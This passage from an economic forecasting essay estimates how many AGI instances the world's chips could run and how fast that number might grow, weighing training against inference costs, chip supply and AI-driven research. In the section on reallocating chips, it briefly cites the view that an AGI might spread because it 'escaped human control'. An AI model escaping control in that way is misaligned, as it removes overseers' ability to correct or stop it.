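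Suppose instead that a company used 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 units to run it. If ten times as much training lets the company run the model with a tenth of the compute, it could use 10 units for each and give its users the same results. The total would fall from 101 units to 20.

More generally, suppose that β orders of magnitude of training compute can replace α orders of magnitude of running compute. Starting from amounts T for training and I for running, the company can reach the same performance with any total of the form:

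total = T × 10^(−βt) + I × 10^(αt)

Here t measures how far the company shifts from training towards running. If T and I are already the cheapest combination, the total is lowest at t = 0. Setting the derivative to zero there gives αI = βT, so the best share for training is α ÷ (α + β). That share is half when one order of magnitude of training replaces one of running, and two thirds when it replaces two. The two kinds of spending differ by more than a factor of ten only if α is more than ten times β or less than a tenth of it, and none of the techniques in the table comes close to that. Erdil thinks the most likely way for the result to fail is that developers use all the known techniques for cutting running costs and still use most of their compute for running.

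By this rule, Davidson's scenario with 10 trillion AGIs looks wasteful. Running 3.5 billion AGIs for a year at 1e16 FLOP/s each would take about 1e33 FLOP, almost a thousand times less than the 1e36 FLOP used for training. If the exchange were one for one over that range, a year of everyone's cognitive work would take the least total computation with a training run about 30 times smaller and about 30 times as much computation per task. Training the AGIs and running them for the year would then take about 3e34 FLOP each.

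If half of the compute goes to running AI, the number of AI workers it supports still depends on how much compute each task needs. If each task takes 1,000 times as many tokens, the same chips can run only a thousandth as many workers. The calculation also assumes that the company wants a large amount of work done as cheaply as possible. A company that mainly wants to be the first to have an AGI might accept a far higher cost per task.

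### Would the first AGI use up the surplus?

The main challenge to the idea that AI workers will be abundant from the start is that a developer with enough chips to run many AGIs needn't wait until it can train one. It could take a weaker model and use the spare computation on each task until the results were good enough. AGI would then arrive sooner but with fewer copies, because each copy would use chips that could have run others. If there were no limit to this trade-off, someone could always get the first AGI by concentrating all their chips on a handful of copies, however many chips the world had.

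Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research put numbers on a milder version in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. He imagined that AI matches top human experts in about three years, at ten times what the experts cost. His calculation went as follows:

- OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on computing, or $570,000 an hour. If that triples every year, it reaches $15 million an hour after three years.
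- A top expert costs $300 an hour, so the AI costs $3,000 for the same work.
- $15 million an hour pays for 5,000 AIs at that price.
- They work about four times as many hours as people, which makes 20,000 human equivalents.

Earlier estimates had implied tens or hundreds of millions. Greenblatt stresses that he did the calculation quickly. The result depends mostly on the price he assumed. Milkweed derived a price of $6 for AI to do an hour of human work from METR's tasks, and at that price the same budget would pay for 10 million. The first AGI would have to cost 500 times that much to be as scarce as he suggests.

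Davidson had described the same exchange a year or more earlier and thought it would speed up automation. In his example, developers do a training run of 1e34 FLOP instead of waiting for one of 1e36 FLOP. They give the resulting AI as much running compute as 100 billion full AGIs would need, but because the model is weaker, it produces only as much as 1 billion of them would. That is still a huge workforce, and it arrives years before the larger training run. When his forecast allowed for this exchange, his best-guess date for full automation came about five years sooner.

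The table extends his example to other training runs and shows how both accounts can be right. It uses his assumptions that a training run one-tenth the size requires ten times as much computation per task, and that the number of chips available for running AI falls in proportion to the size of the training run.

| Training run (effective FLOP) | AGIs the chips could run at 1e16 FLOP/s each | Computation per task | Workers |
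|---|---|---|---|
| 1e36 | 10 trillion | normal | 10 trillion |
| 1e35 | 1 trillion | 10 times | 100 billion |
| 1e34 | 100 billion | 100 times | 1 billion |
| 1e33 | 10 billion | 1,000 times | 10 million |
| 1e32 | 1 billion | 10,000 times | 100,000 |

Each tenfold cut in training compute reduces the number of AI workers a hundredfold, because there are fewer chips and each worker needs more of them. Trading training compute for more computation per task can bring full automation forward only as far as a training run of about 2e34 FLOP, where there are just enough AI workers to replace all 3.5 billion employed people. The trade can bring the first AGI forward much further, but there would then be few AI workers.

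Using more computation on each task can make up for a smaller training run, but only up to a point. Davidson thought this could shrink the training run needed for full automation by a factor of 10 to 1,000, possibly more. If the limit is a factor of 10, there would still be enough computing power to run 100 billion AI workers when the first AGI arrives, so there would be no shortage. If the limit is a factor of 1,000, there would be enough for only 10 million, and training runs would have to grow about twentyfold before AI could replace everyone. Davidson estimated that the largest training run, measured in effective compute, would roughly triple each year if AI did nothing to speed up its own development. At that pace, the wait would be about two and a half years.

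The starting surplus matters just as much. If AGI took 1e31 FLOP to train, with the computation needed to run it unchanged, cutting the training run to a tenth of its size would reduce the number of workers from 320 million to 3 million.

Cost sets another limit. Few employers would pay $3,000 for an hour's work that a person does for $300, so most of the demand would come from work that people can't do fast enough, such as AI research. Greenblatt points out that a developer might get more from its chips by using less computation per task and completing more tasks. Davidson suggests in a footnote to the *Takeoff speeds report* that in such a case it would be more meaningful to track when automating a task becomes profitable than when AI can first do it. So part of the disagreement is about whether to date AGI from the first expensive demonstration or from when it can compete with people on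 price.

### A thousand times the tokens

Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5, scaled up to the world's chips in 2026, was about 300 million workers. Epoch AI's more recent *The finances of AI* supports a number of that size. It estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. If each agent worked as fast as a person and never stopped, they would do the work of 140 to 720 million employees.

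If the first AGI needed 1,000 times as many tokens for the same work, the available chips could do the work of 300,000 people instead of 300 million. That is less than 0.01% of the world's employed people. A developer with a tenth of the chips could run the equivalent of 30,000 workers. Roughly 50,000 researchers already work on leading AI software, so even AI research wouldn't speed up much at first.

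The loss would be temporary, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less computation. If the computation needed for each task fell tenfold a year, the number of workers would return to 300 million after three years. If it fell fivefold a year, the recovery would take a little over four years. These times assume the number of chips stays the same.

A factor of 1,000 is probably pessimistic for the average task, because most work may not need that much computation even if the hardest work does. If 1% of all work took 1,000 times as many tokens and the rest took the usual number, the average would rise elevenfold, and the chips of 2026 could run about 27 million workers. If 10% of all work took 1,000 times as many, they could run 3 million.

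Time is a constraint too. If the AGI needed a thousand times as many tokens as GPT-5 uses for an hour's worth of software work, and produced them one after another at 100 tokens per second, it would take between 12 days and four months. To keep up with a person, it would have to do most of its thinking in parallel, for example by making thousands of attempts and choosing between them. That works best when answers are easy to check.

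There is also little sign yet that AI is getting more expensive relative to the people it could replace. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord starts from METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can do has grown exponentially for years, and asks whether the agents' costs have too. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons a model might use more computation per task. The task may be larger, and so would also have taken a person longer, or the model may need more computation for each hour of human work. Only the second reduces the number of AI workers a chip can run. A model that uses ten times as many tokens on a job that would take a person ten times as long costs no more per hour of human work.

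The post concludes that most recent progress probably hasn't come from spending more and more relative to the cost of human labour. In another post, Redwood Research estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% horizon, the task length at which they succeed half the time, for roughly 3% of what a person would cost. This share hasn't risen as the models have improved. A thousandfold increase, to 30 times the human cost, would be a sharp break from that trend, as would the increase of about 300-fold that Greenblatt's scenario requires.

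The break could still happen at the last step to AGI. METR's tasks are mostly software tasks with automatic scoring, which suit AI unusually well. An AGI also has to do the work that current models fail at, and succeed more than half the time. A developer close to that goal might well spend hundreds of times more per task to be first.

### How fast does the cost fall?

The recovery times depend on how quickly a fixed level of performance gets cheaper, which can happen even while the price per token rises. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Epoch AI calculates that the cost fell roughly threefold, which means that the price per token nearly tripled. A threefold fall in cost over eight months is equivalent to about a fivefold fall in a year.

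Most published trends give the price per token of models that reach the same score. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that prices fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025, with yearly rates ranging from about 10-fold to 1,000-fold depending on the level of performance. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, and almost 32-fold for the strongest models. Competition, rather than efficiency, may explain part of these falls. *How Fast is Algorithmic Progress in AI Inference?* found that prices fell significantly less among openly licensed models than among all models.

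*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) reports much lower rates. Zhu collected about 21,000 posted prices, estimated each model's capability from its scores on many benchmarks, and calculated how the price of a token changed for models of equal capability. From January 2025 to July 2026, that price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval from 10% to 59%. Existing models hardly changed in price, and the decline came in steps when better models entered the market at similar prices. There was no decline from January to July 2026.

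The gap between 40% and fivefold has several causes. One is that Zhu averages over all the models on sale, while the other studies follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score. But when he followed the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability, its price still fell only 2.3-fold a year. For 56 models with usage records in 2025, however, he found a sevenfold fall, or 22-fold when he gave more weight to the most-used models. The rates vary so much between samples that none of them is firm.

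Zhu also found a reason to doubt the faster estimates, because newer models scored on six of the nine benchmarks he could test as if they had seen some of the questions in training. Leaving out those six hardly changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated price decline, by more than half in one version of the calculation. Epoch has a similar worry about its own figures, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere. A cheap model that matches an AGI's scores might therefore be unable to do the AGI's job.

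The number of AI workers depends more on the cost of a completed task than on any token price. After adjusting for quality, Zhu couldn't establish that this cost had fallen. But he had only one measurement of how many tokens each model uses, from the summer of 2026, and applied it to all earlier months. Emberson and Roodman (2026), whom he cites, tracked the cost of completing tasks across models and token budgets and estimated that it had fallen 13-fold each year since 2023. Zhu's data can't test that estimate because they cover only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. Epoch AI puts the overall trend very roughly at a five- to tenfold fall each year.

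| Measure | Yearly fall | Years to make up a factor of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a given performance, strongest models | 32-fold | 2.0 |
| Cost of a completed task (Emberson and Roodman) | 13-fold | 2.7 |
| Epoch's overall trend, upper end | 10-fold | 3.0 |
| Epoch's overall trend, lower end | 5-fold | 4.3 |
| Cheapest model above a fairly high capability (Zhu) | 2.3-fold | 8.2 |
| Average token price at equal capability (Zhu) | 1.7-fold | 13.5 |

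The most reasonable range to use is a five- to tenfold fall in cost per year, because it accounts for how many tokens a task needs. But part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware. Greenblatt estimates that computing per dollar grows 1.3 to 1.5 times a year. Excluding that gain, the work a fixed set of chips can do rises roughly 3.3- to 7.7-fold a year, and making up a factor of 1,000 takes between 3.4 and 5.7 years. It would take longer if lower profit margins explain some of the remaining fall in cost, as they may.

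Gundlach and colleagues found that reaching the best available performance keeps getting more expensive, even as each older level of performance gets much cheaper. Ord worries that progress that depends on longer thinking time could leave a lasting burden, because that time costs money with every use. He studied models that were the best available when they came out, and Epoch AI objects that this misses how much cheaper the same results become later. In its example, if recreating the web interface of a complicated economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it, the price could be $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. A chip shortage could widen the price gap between the newest and older capabilities for a while. In its study of a possible compute crunch, Epoch AI expects scarcity to raise the price of the best models while everyday users move to smaller ones that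 soon catch up.

AGI is a fixed level of performance, so once it exists its cost should fall like that of any older capability. Greenblatt expects this to happen quickly. GPT-4o mini was about 100 times cheaper than GPT-4 and roughly as capable, which he calculates as a 20-fold improvement a year, and he thinks AIs doing AI research could speed that up. At 50-fold a year, his 20,000 AI workers would become a million in one year. When a reader asked how long the scarcity would last, Greenblatt answered that three months or less seemed plausible. For that to happen, a few tens of thousands of expensive AI researchers would have to fit at least a year of already very fast progress into three months. Their developer would also have to use the savings to run more workers, when it could instead make each worker smarter. Greenblatt expects that by the time expert-level AI is abundant, there will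 also be much more capable AI that is still scarce.

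## How fast could the number of AI workers grow after the first AGI?

The number of AI workers can grow in three ways. Companies can move existing chips from other uses to AGI, manufacturers can build more chips, and developers can reduce the computing power each worker needs. These gains multiply, so if AGI's share of the chips doubled, the stock of chips tripled and each chip could run five times as many workers, there would be 30 times as many workers.

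### Moving existing chips to AGI

If an AGI needed as much computing power as GPT-5, OpenAI's own chips could do the work of about 25 million people in 2026 by Epoch's median estimate, and all the world's chips the work of 290 million. Moving every chip to AGI would therefore increase the number of AI workers more than tenfold, but only once.

Steven Byrnes and the 2024 essay that compared five ways of counting the first AGIs disagreed about the speed of this move. The essay counted only as many chips as the AGI's training had used. Its reasons were that a company would have to compete fiercely with other firms for chips, and that a government would probably keep its AGI off any computers outside the project for security.

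Byrnes replied that a company with an AGI could use it to do any remote job as well as a highly skilled person, including founding companies. The company could turn computing power directly into revenue, so it could outbid a cloud provider's other customers and use the earnings to rent more chips. If two companies had such an AGI, they would bid against each other, but the provider's chips would run AGIs whichever won. He accepted that a cautious government or company might keep its AGI on its own machines, but expected this to last only a few months. The AGI could also spread without anyone renting chips if somebody leaked it or it escaped human control.

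Another reader answered that the company could earn money only as fast as its customers decided to spend it, and that cloud providers have contracts with other clients. The essay's writers agreed that contracts would make some chips unavailable, and said it wasn't obvious how fast a developer could get more. They also listed events that might keep AI at about human level for years, such as a government-ordered pause or a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of new chips. Byrnes pointed out that a shortage of new chips wouldn't stop anyone from running an existing AGI on chips already installed.

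His argument about bidding is strong if AGI is cheap to run. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, each doing an eight-hour day, one chip does five hours of human work every hour. If customers paid $10 for an hour of work, the chip would bring in $50 an hour, while renting it costs about $2. But if the AGI needed a thousand times as many tokens, the chip would do only 18 seconds of work an hour, and customers would have to pay $400 per hour of work to cover the rent. People running such an AGI would outbid other users for chips only when the work was unusually valuable.

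Developers are already taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Its computing power roughly quadrupled each year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. By then, OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the chips in operation. If they started from 20% and quadrupled their computing power each year while the world's stock tripled, they would use about 40% of it after two and a half years and about 80% after five.

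A company with an AGI could probably add computing power faster than OpenAI and Anthropic have with AI that falls short of AGI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and its spending on computing reportedly rose from about $3 billion in that quarter to $6 billion in the next. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its competitor xAI. That is about a quarter of the computing power Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

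So contracts and rivalry don't always keep chips where they are. But these purchases contributed to a rise of about 30% in the hourly price of renting a chip, and a developer that tried to rent most of the world's chips at once would push the price up much further. Google and Meta together own about a third of those chips and are developing their own AI, so they may not want to give them up. A developer could plausibly double its computing power within months of finishing an AGI, but getting the AGI running on most of the world's chips would probably take a year or more.

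### Building more chips

The world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. The largest cloud companies have been increasing their spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Epoch AI estimates that these two trends are enough for the stock to grow two- to threefold a year, and expects growth in 2026 to be similar to growth in 2025.

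Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Investment in AI chips and data centres will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output, and already uses up most of the operating profits of the companies investing the most. Once the leading developers have taken over most of the existing chips, they can keep quadrupling their computing power only if this investment more than doubles every year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would have to exceed $8 trillion in 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. An AGI might do that, but investors would need to expect the growth before it arrived.

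The stock would keep growing for years even if spending stopped rising. After a year in which the stock tripled, two thirds of the chips are new. If companies then spent the same amount each year, and chips became 30% more cost-effective annually, the stock would grow 1.9-fold in the first year, 1.6-fold in the second and 1.5-fold in the third.

Factories set another limit. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario *AI 2027*, expected better chip designs to add 1.35-fold a year to computing power and higher production to add 1.65-fold, for a total of about 2.25-fold. The forecast breaks production down into three steps:

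- **Wafers.** Factories print the processors on discs of silicon. AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in 2023, so there was plenty of room to take capacity from phones and other products. These lines were expanding by only about 15% a year.
- **Packaging.** TSMC joins each processor to its memory with very dense connections. AI chips already used most of this capacity, which grew 2.5-fold in 2024, but TSMC planned to expand it only 1.6-fold a year through 2026.
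- **Memory.** AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which mostly come from the Korean company SK Hynix. Production also grew 2.5-fold in 2024, and the company was planning for 1.6-fold growth in demand.

Dean expected packaging and memory to limit chip production until 2027. After that, he thought a lack of wafers would slow the growth in production from 1.65-fold to about 1.25-fold a year. Because chip designs would also improve, the total computing power of the chips made each year would then grow about 1.7-fold annually.

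Dean's forecast has been a little too low so far. He projected a stock of 8.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and 18 million a year later, which is 2.1-fold growth. Epoch later estimated that 20 million chips had been sold by the end of 2025, after growth of about threefold. Manufacturers expanded faster than Dean expected, but wafers are still limited, and he expected that limit to matter only once AI was using much of TSMC's advanced capacity.

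An AGI couldn't do much about any of this in its first year. Installing finished chips is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months to install them in early 2025 and weeks by the end of the year. New capacity takes much longer. In April 2026, Anthropic signed contracts with Amazon and Google for several gigawatts of computing, which will come online over several years. AI could design better chips, but Dean expected this to raise the efficiency of the average chip of 2027 only from 2.2 to 2.4 times that of the H100.

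Electricity would become a problem if developers increased the number of AI workers only by adding chips. At 15 workers per H100-equivalent, replacing all 3.5 billion employed people would take about 230 million H100-equivalents. Dean projected that each H100-equivalent would use 550 watts in 2027, so together they would draw 130 gigawatts, about twice what he expected all AI data centres to use by then. Running ten times as many workers would take about 1,300 gigawatts, nearly as much as the total power capacity he projected for the United States. To reach a worker ratio of 10, developers would almost certainly also have to reduce the electricity each worker uses.

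### The 25-fold estimate

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the "AI population", the number of AIs of a given ability that the available chips can run, could grow about 25-fold a year. This is because the compute available for running AI grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the compute needed to run each AI falls about tenfold.

The tenfold figure comes from prices. When OpenAI released a version of GPT-3.5 in late 2022, it charged $20 for a million tokens. By early 2025, a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1 cost around $0.04 for the same number and scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The price of that level of performance had fallen 500-fold in less than three years.

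Falling prices partly reflect cheaper hardware, so multiplying them by the growth in chips counts some of the same progress twice. According to the paper, a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computing power each year, and dividing the tenfold improvement by that leaves about 7.4-fold. But the 2.5-fold estimate for growth in chips is too low. It is based mainly on a figure of 2.3-fold a year for Nvidia chips alone since 2019, and Epoch's newer figure for all the main designers is 3.3-fold. Multiplying 7.4 by 3.3 gives 24, almost the same as the original result.

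The theoretical argument for the tenfold figure is weaker. Effective training compute grows more than tenfold a year, and the paper assumes that doubling it roughly halves the cost of running a model with the same abilities. This agrees with Jones's board-game experiments, in which ten times as much training reduced the computation needed during play by a factor of 15. For language models, however, the Chinchilla rule implies that halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute, according to a footnote in the paper. Tenfold growth in effective training compute would then cut the running cost only about threefold each year.

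Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated more cautiously how fast running efficiency would grow. Training efficiency had doubled about every eight months, but they thought this was too slow because it left out improvements made after training. The cost of running a model of given performance had halved about every four months, which they thought was too fast because it included cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. They chose a doubling time of six months, or fourfold growth a year. Combined with 3.3-fold growth in chips, that gives 13-fold growth in the number of workers a year.

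Excluding the effect of cheaper hardware, the earlier evidence on falling costs suggests that a fixed set of chips can do 3.3 to 7.7 times as much work each year as the year before. With the same growth in chips, the number of AI workers would grow 11- to 25-fold a year, which puts the 25-fold estimate at the top of a reasonable range. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also has a slower scenario for the coming decade. Each year, the computing power used to train AI and the computing power used to run it both grow 2.5-fold, and algorithms improve twofold. The number of workers would still grow at least 12-fold a year.

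All these rates assume that developers use the whole improvement to run more workers of the same ability, but developers usually prefer a better model to a cheaper one. A developer with an AGI might run fewer, more capable workers, and counting workers would then underestimate how much work they could do. The paper adds that improvements made after training could raise the growth in total research effort to 75-fold or more a year. But anyone estimating when there will be enough AI accountants can't count the same improvement as both more accountants and better ones.

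### If the first AGIs work on AI research

These growth rates come from years in which people did most of the research. The computers of 2026 could already run more AI workers than there are people working on leading AI software, so a developer could have the first copies work on making AGI cheaper. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the current trend points towards AI that, "given enough compute", designs and develops its own successor, though it adds that "we are not there yet".

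Eth and Davidson expect that AI able to automate all AI research would soon do the work of millions of top researchers. They guess that the efficiency of AI software would then double every one or two months instead of every six. Whether progress would keep accelerating depends on the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research ever done doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency leads to enough extra research that the next doubling comes sooner. If r is below 1, the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than the AI researchers improve, so progress slows.

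The table shows, using their formula, how long it would take before the same number of chips could run 1,000 times as many AI workers, which is about ten doublings. It assumes that the first doubling takes a month and that all progress goes into running more workers.

| Returns to research (r) | Time for each doubling | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the one before | 4.5 years |
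| 1 | Always one month | 10 months |
| 3 | 37% shorter than the one before | Less than 3 months |

Eth and Davidson think r is probably between 1 and 4. The most relevant evidence is Epoch's analysis of image-recognition software, which gave a central estimate of 1.4 and a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software ranged from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson then raised their own estimate because these studies leave out new abilities and improvements made after training. The image study measured the computing power needed to train a model rather than to run one, and it used the number of people publishing in the field to measure research effort. It therefore gives some reason to expect acceleration, but doesn't rule out an r slightly below 1.

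Dean gives the most detailed forecast of an AI research workforce. He forecasts that by the end of 2027 the leading company will use 15% to 20% of the world's computing power. It would need only 6% of its chips, or about a million H100-equivalents, to run about a million copies of a superhuman AI at 50 times human thinking speed. His table for the last quarter of 2027 gives lower figures of 600,000 copies and 430 tokens a second per copy, which is 43 times the ten tokens a second used earlier for a person.

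Since the copies never stop working, they would do the work of between 110 and 210 million employees. That is 7 to 14 times as many workers per chip as Epoch's median estimate for GPT-5. The figure is higher because Dean assumes specialised chips and a model that shrinks from 10 trillion to 2 trillion parameters during 2027 while becoming far more capable. If all the 100 million H100-equivalents he expected worldwide could run such workers equally well, the worker ratio would be between 3 and 6. But most of the efficiency comes from the acceleration in research that his scenario assumes, so the forecast is not independent evidence that research will accelerate.

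### Experiments need chips too

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and any chips their employer uses for experiments can't run AI workers at the same time. Dean forecasts that experiments will use 35% of the leading company's chips by late 2027, up from 4% in 2024. He allocates only 6% to running AI researchers because more of them would help little without more experiments.

Even 35% would leave each AI researcher short of computing power. In Dean's forecast, that share is about 5 million H100-equivalents, or five to nine for each copy. Because each copy thinks more than 40 times as fast as a person, it would have at most 0.2 H100-equivalents for as much thinking as one person does in the same time. At the end of 2025, the five leading developers had about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. If they used half of them for research and had about 10,000 staff between them, each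 employee had around 300, over a thousand times what an AI researcher would have for the same amount of thinking.

Whether that would stop progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. More researchers could choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, the economists Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this at four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that time, and they looked at how far the companies shifted from people to computing in response. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 if labour and computing can readily replace each other. If it is zero, extra researchers are useless without extra computing power.

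Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. Counting all research computing equally gave an elasticity of 2.6, so a large AI workforce could keep speeding up research with a fixed number of chips. Counting how many experiments a company could run at nearly the size of its largest models gave an elasticity of about zero. The price of computing had fallen, but the largest models had grown so quickly that the price of a full-size experiment had risen faster than wages. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, as they would if experiments were essential.

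Neither result is reliable. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training. That assumption matters most for the pessimistic version, because it predetermines how many full-size experiments a company could run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate for OpenAI in 2024, with 90% of research and development computing going to experiments and only 10% to final training runs.

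Eth and Davidson respond to the problem of experiments by noting that better algorithms also let each experiment use less computing power. This helps if researchers keep testing models of the same ability, but not if they always need to test at the size of the latest model, because developers will use the same algorithms to make that model larger. Training also takes time, so a developer that needs a new 100-day training run for each improvement can't double its efficiency every month unless it finds improvements that don't require retraining or makes the runs much shorter.

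These limits may apply less to making an existing AGI run on less computation than to making a smarter one. Researchers can quickly check whether a new program produces the same tokens with less computation, and Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check. They also warn that such gains can run out. If a program already reaches 50% of a chip's maximum speed, improving it can at most double the output. Efficiency could therefore improve quickly for a short time, then stop improving once the easy gains are gone.

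Cunningham and colleagues also estimated whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. For that to happen, each extra point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the real figure has been around 9% since coding agents appeared. Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation and say the effect has been getting stronger. The estimate is for AI that still needs people for much of the work, so an AGI could be well above the 15% threshold.

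Research could also slow down if some tasks remained that only people could do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models this by separating progress that gets more research out of each chip from progress that reduces the share of these tasks. By definition, few of them would remain once AGI exists. Shortages of computing power for training or experiments would then limit research more, but the model doesn't cover them.

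If research does need more chips, the money that AGI earns can pay for them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines AI's effect on research with the effect of higher output on research funding. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years, and bottlenecks don't prevent it if automation advances fast enough. Six years is much longer than the months that software alone might take.

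### How long the wait would be

Suppose one developer's chips can run enough AGIs to replace 1% of the world's workers, so the ratio of AI workers to human workers is 0.01. By Epoch's median estimate, OpenAI would be close to this ratio in 2026 if it used all its chips to run AGIs. For the ratio to reach 10, the number of AI workers must grow 1,000-fold. If that number grows by a factor of g each year, this takes log(1,000) ÷ log(g) years.

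| Growth per year | Source of growth | Years from 0.01 to 1 | Years from 1 to 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | New chips, if wafers run short | 8.7 | 4.3 | 13.0 |
| 2.5-fold | Running compute in the 25-fold estimate | 5.0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3.3-fold | New chips at the rate since 2022 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 5.8 |
| 10-fold | New chips and modest efficiency gains | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| 25-fold | New chips and fast efficiency gains | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2.1 |

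The time from 1 to 10 corresponds to the first part of the capital wait, which Davidson expected to be very short. It lasts about a year or less if AGI keeps getting cheaper at recent rates, but two to four years if the world relies on new chips alone.

The table doesn't include moving existing chips to AGI. If the developer could rent enough of them to raise the ratio from 0.01 to 0.1 almost immediately, the remaining wait would be two years at tenfold growth and 1.4 years at 25-fold. In reality, the chips would be moved while this growth was happening, so the total wait would be between these times and the ones in the table.

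Research by AGIs could shorten the wait further. If software efficiency doubled every two months while the number of chips grew 3.3-fold a year, the ratio would rise from 0.01 to 10 in about 15 months. If efficiency doubled every month, the same rise would take nine months. If the need for experiments limits progress, the rates of 10- to 25-fold are a better guide, and they could fall as the growth in chips slows.

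The starting ratio is very uncertain, but that matters less when growth is fast. If each AGI needs ten times as much computing power as assumed, the wait is longer by two and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth, one year at tenfold and less than nine months at 25-fold.

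## How much human work would be replaced if compute were scarce, or abundant?

Suppose an AGI needs half an hour on an H100 to do an hour of human work that now pays $50. An hour on the chip then does $100 worth of human work, so an employer could pay up to $100 to rent it before hiring a person became cheaper. If there are plenty of chips, competition keeps the rent near $2 an hour, and the AI does the $50 job for $1. If there are too few, employers bid against each other and the rent can rise towards $100. AI work then costs almost as much as human work, so employers gain little by switching.

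When chips are scarce, they go to whoever bids the most per hour of use. How much someone will bid depends on both what the work pays and how much compute it takes, as these hypothetical jobs show.

| Work | Human pay per hour | H100-hours for one hour of work | Highest worthwhile rent per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | $20 | 0.05 | $400 |
| Programming | $50 | 0.5 | $100 |
| Research mathematics | $100 | 50 | $2 |

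At a rent of $100, AGI would take over customer support and some programming. Mathematicians would keep their jobs, even though AGI could do the work.

A rent of $100 could last only while there was enough well-paid work left for chips to take over. In his report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson puts world output at about $100 trillion a year, with about half going to workers. If 3.5 billion people each work 2,000 hours a year, average pay is about $7 an hour. At half a chip-hour per hour of work, replacing an average worker would justify a rent of only $14 per chip-hour. The rent would fall as the number of chips grew and AI moved on to less well-paid work. People who lost their jobs would also compete for other work, pushing down wages there and lowering the rent further.

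During a shortage, most of the gain goes to the owners of the chips and the AI, because customers pay about as much as before. This gives the owners a strong reason to build more. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), a review of the arguments about AI and economic growth, puts the price of an H100 at about $30,000. A chip earning $100 an hour would recover that in less than two weeks, compared with about 20 months at $2 an hour, not counting electricity.

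Korinek and Suh describe a similar sequence, treating compute as capital that can't switch to other kinds of work. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a new batch of tasks, no compute exists for them yet. The first chips earn as much as the workers they replace, so all new investment goes into chips, and wages fall as AI takes over. Once AI does the whole batch, everyone works on the remaining tasks. Wages rise again, and the return on compute drops until it matches the return on other machines. They warn that this adjustment may take a long time.

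### When the price of compute sets wages

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, follows an economy with AGI into the long run. He describes AGI as a recipe for turning compute into any kind of work. For each kind:

work done = human labour + compute used ÷ α

Here α is the compute needed to do one unit of a given kind of work. With AGI, α is finite for every kind of work, but the total compute used can't exceed the stock. AI may therefore not be used for a job it can do, because the compute is worth more elsewhere.

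Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck and supplementary work. Output can't keep rising unless the amount of bottleneck work also rises or its value increases without limit. His examples include producing energy, delivering goods, advancing science and maintaining infrastructure. Supplementary work can stay at a fixed level without holding the economy back. Examples might be crafts, hospitality, judging court cases and, he suggests, academic economics.

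If compute keeps growing, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. Otherwise, the supply of some essential kind of work would stay fixed while everything else grew, and it would become worthwhile to move compute there. People can still do bottleneck work alongside AI, and they may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves. Leaving that last part out, output becomes:

output = A × (compute + the compute that human workers save)

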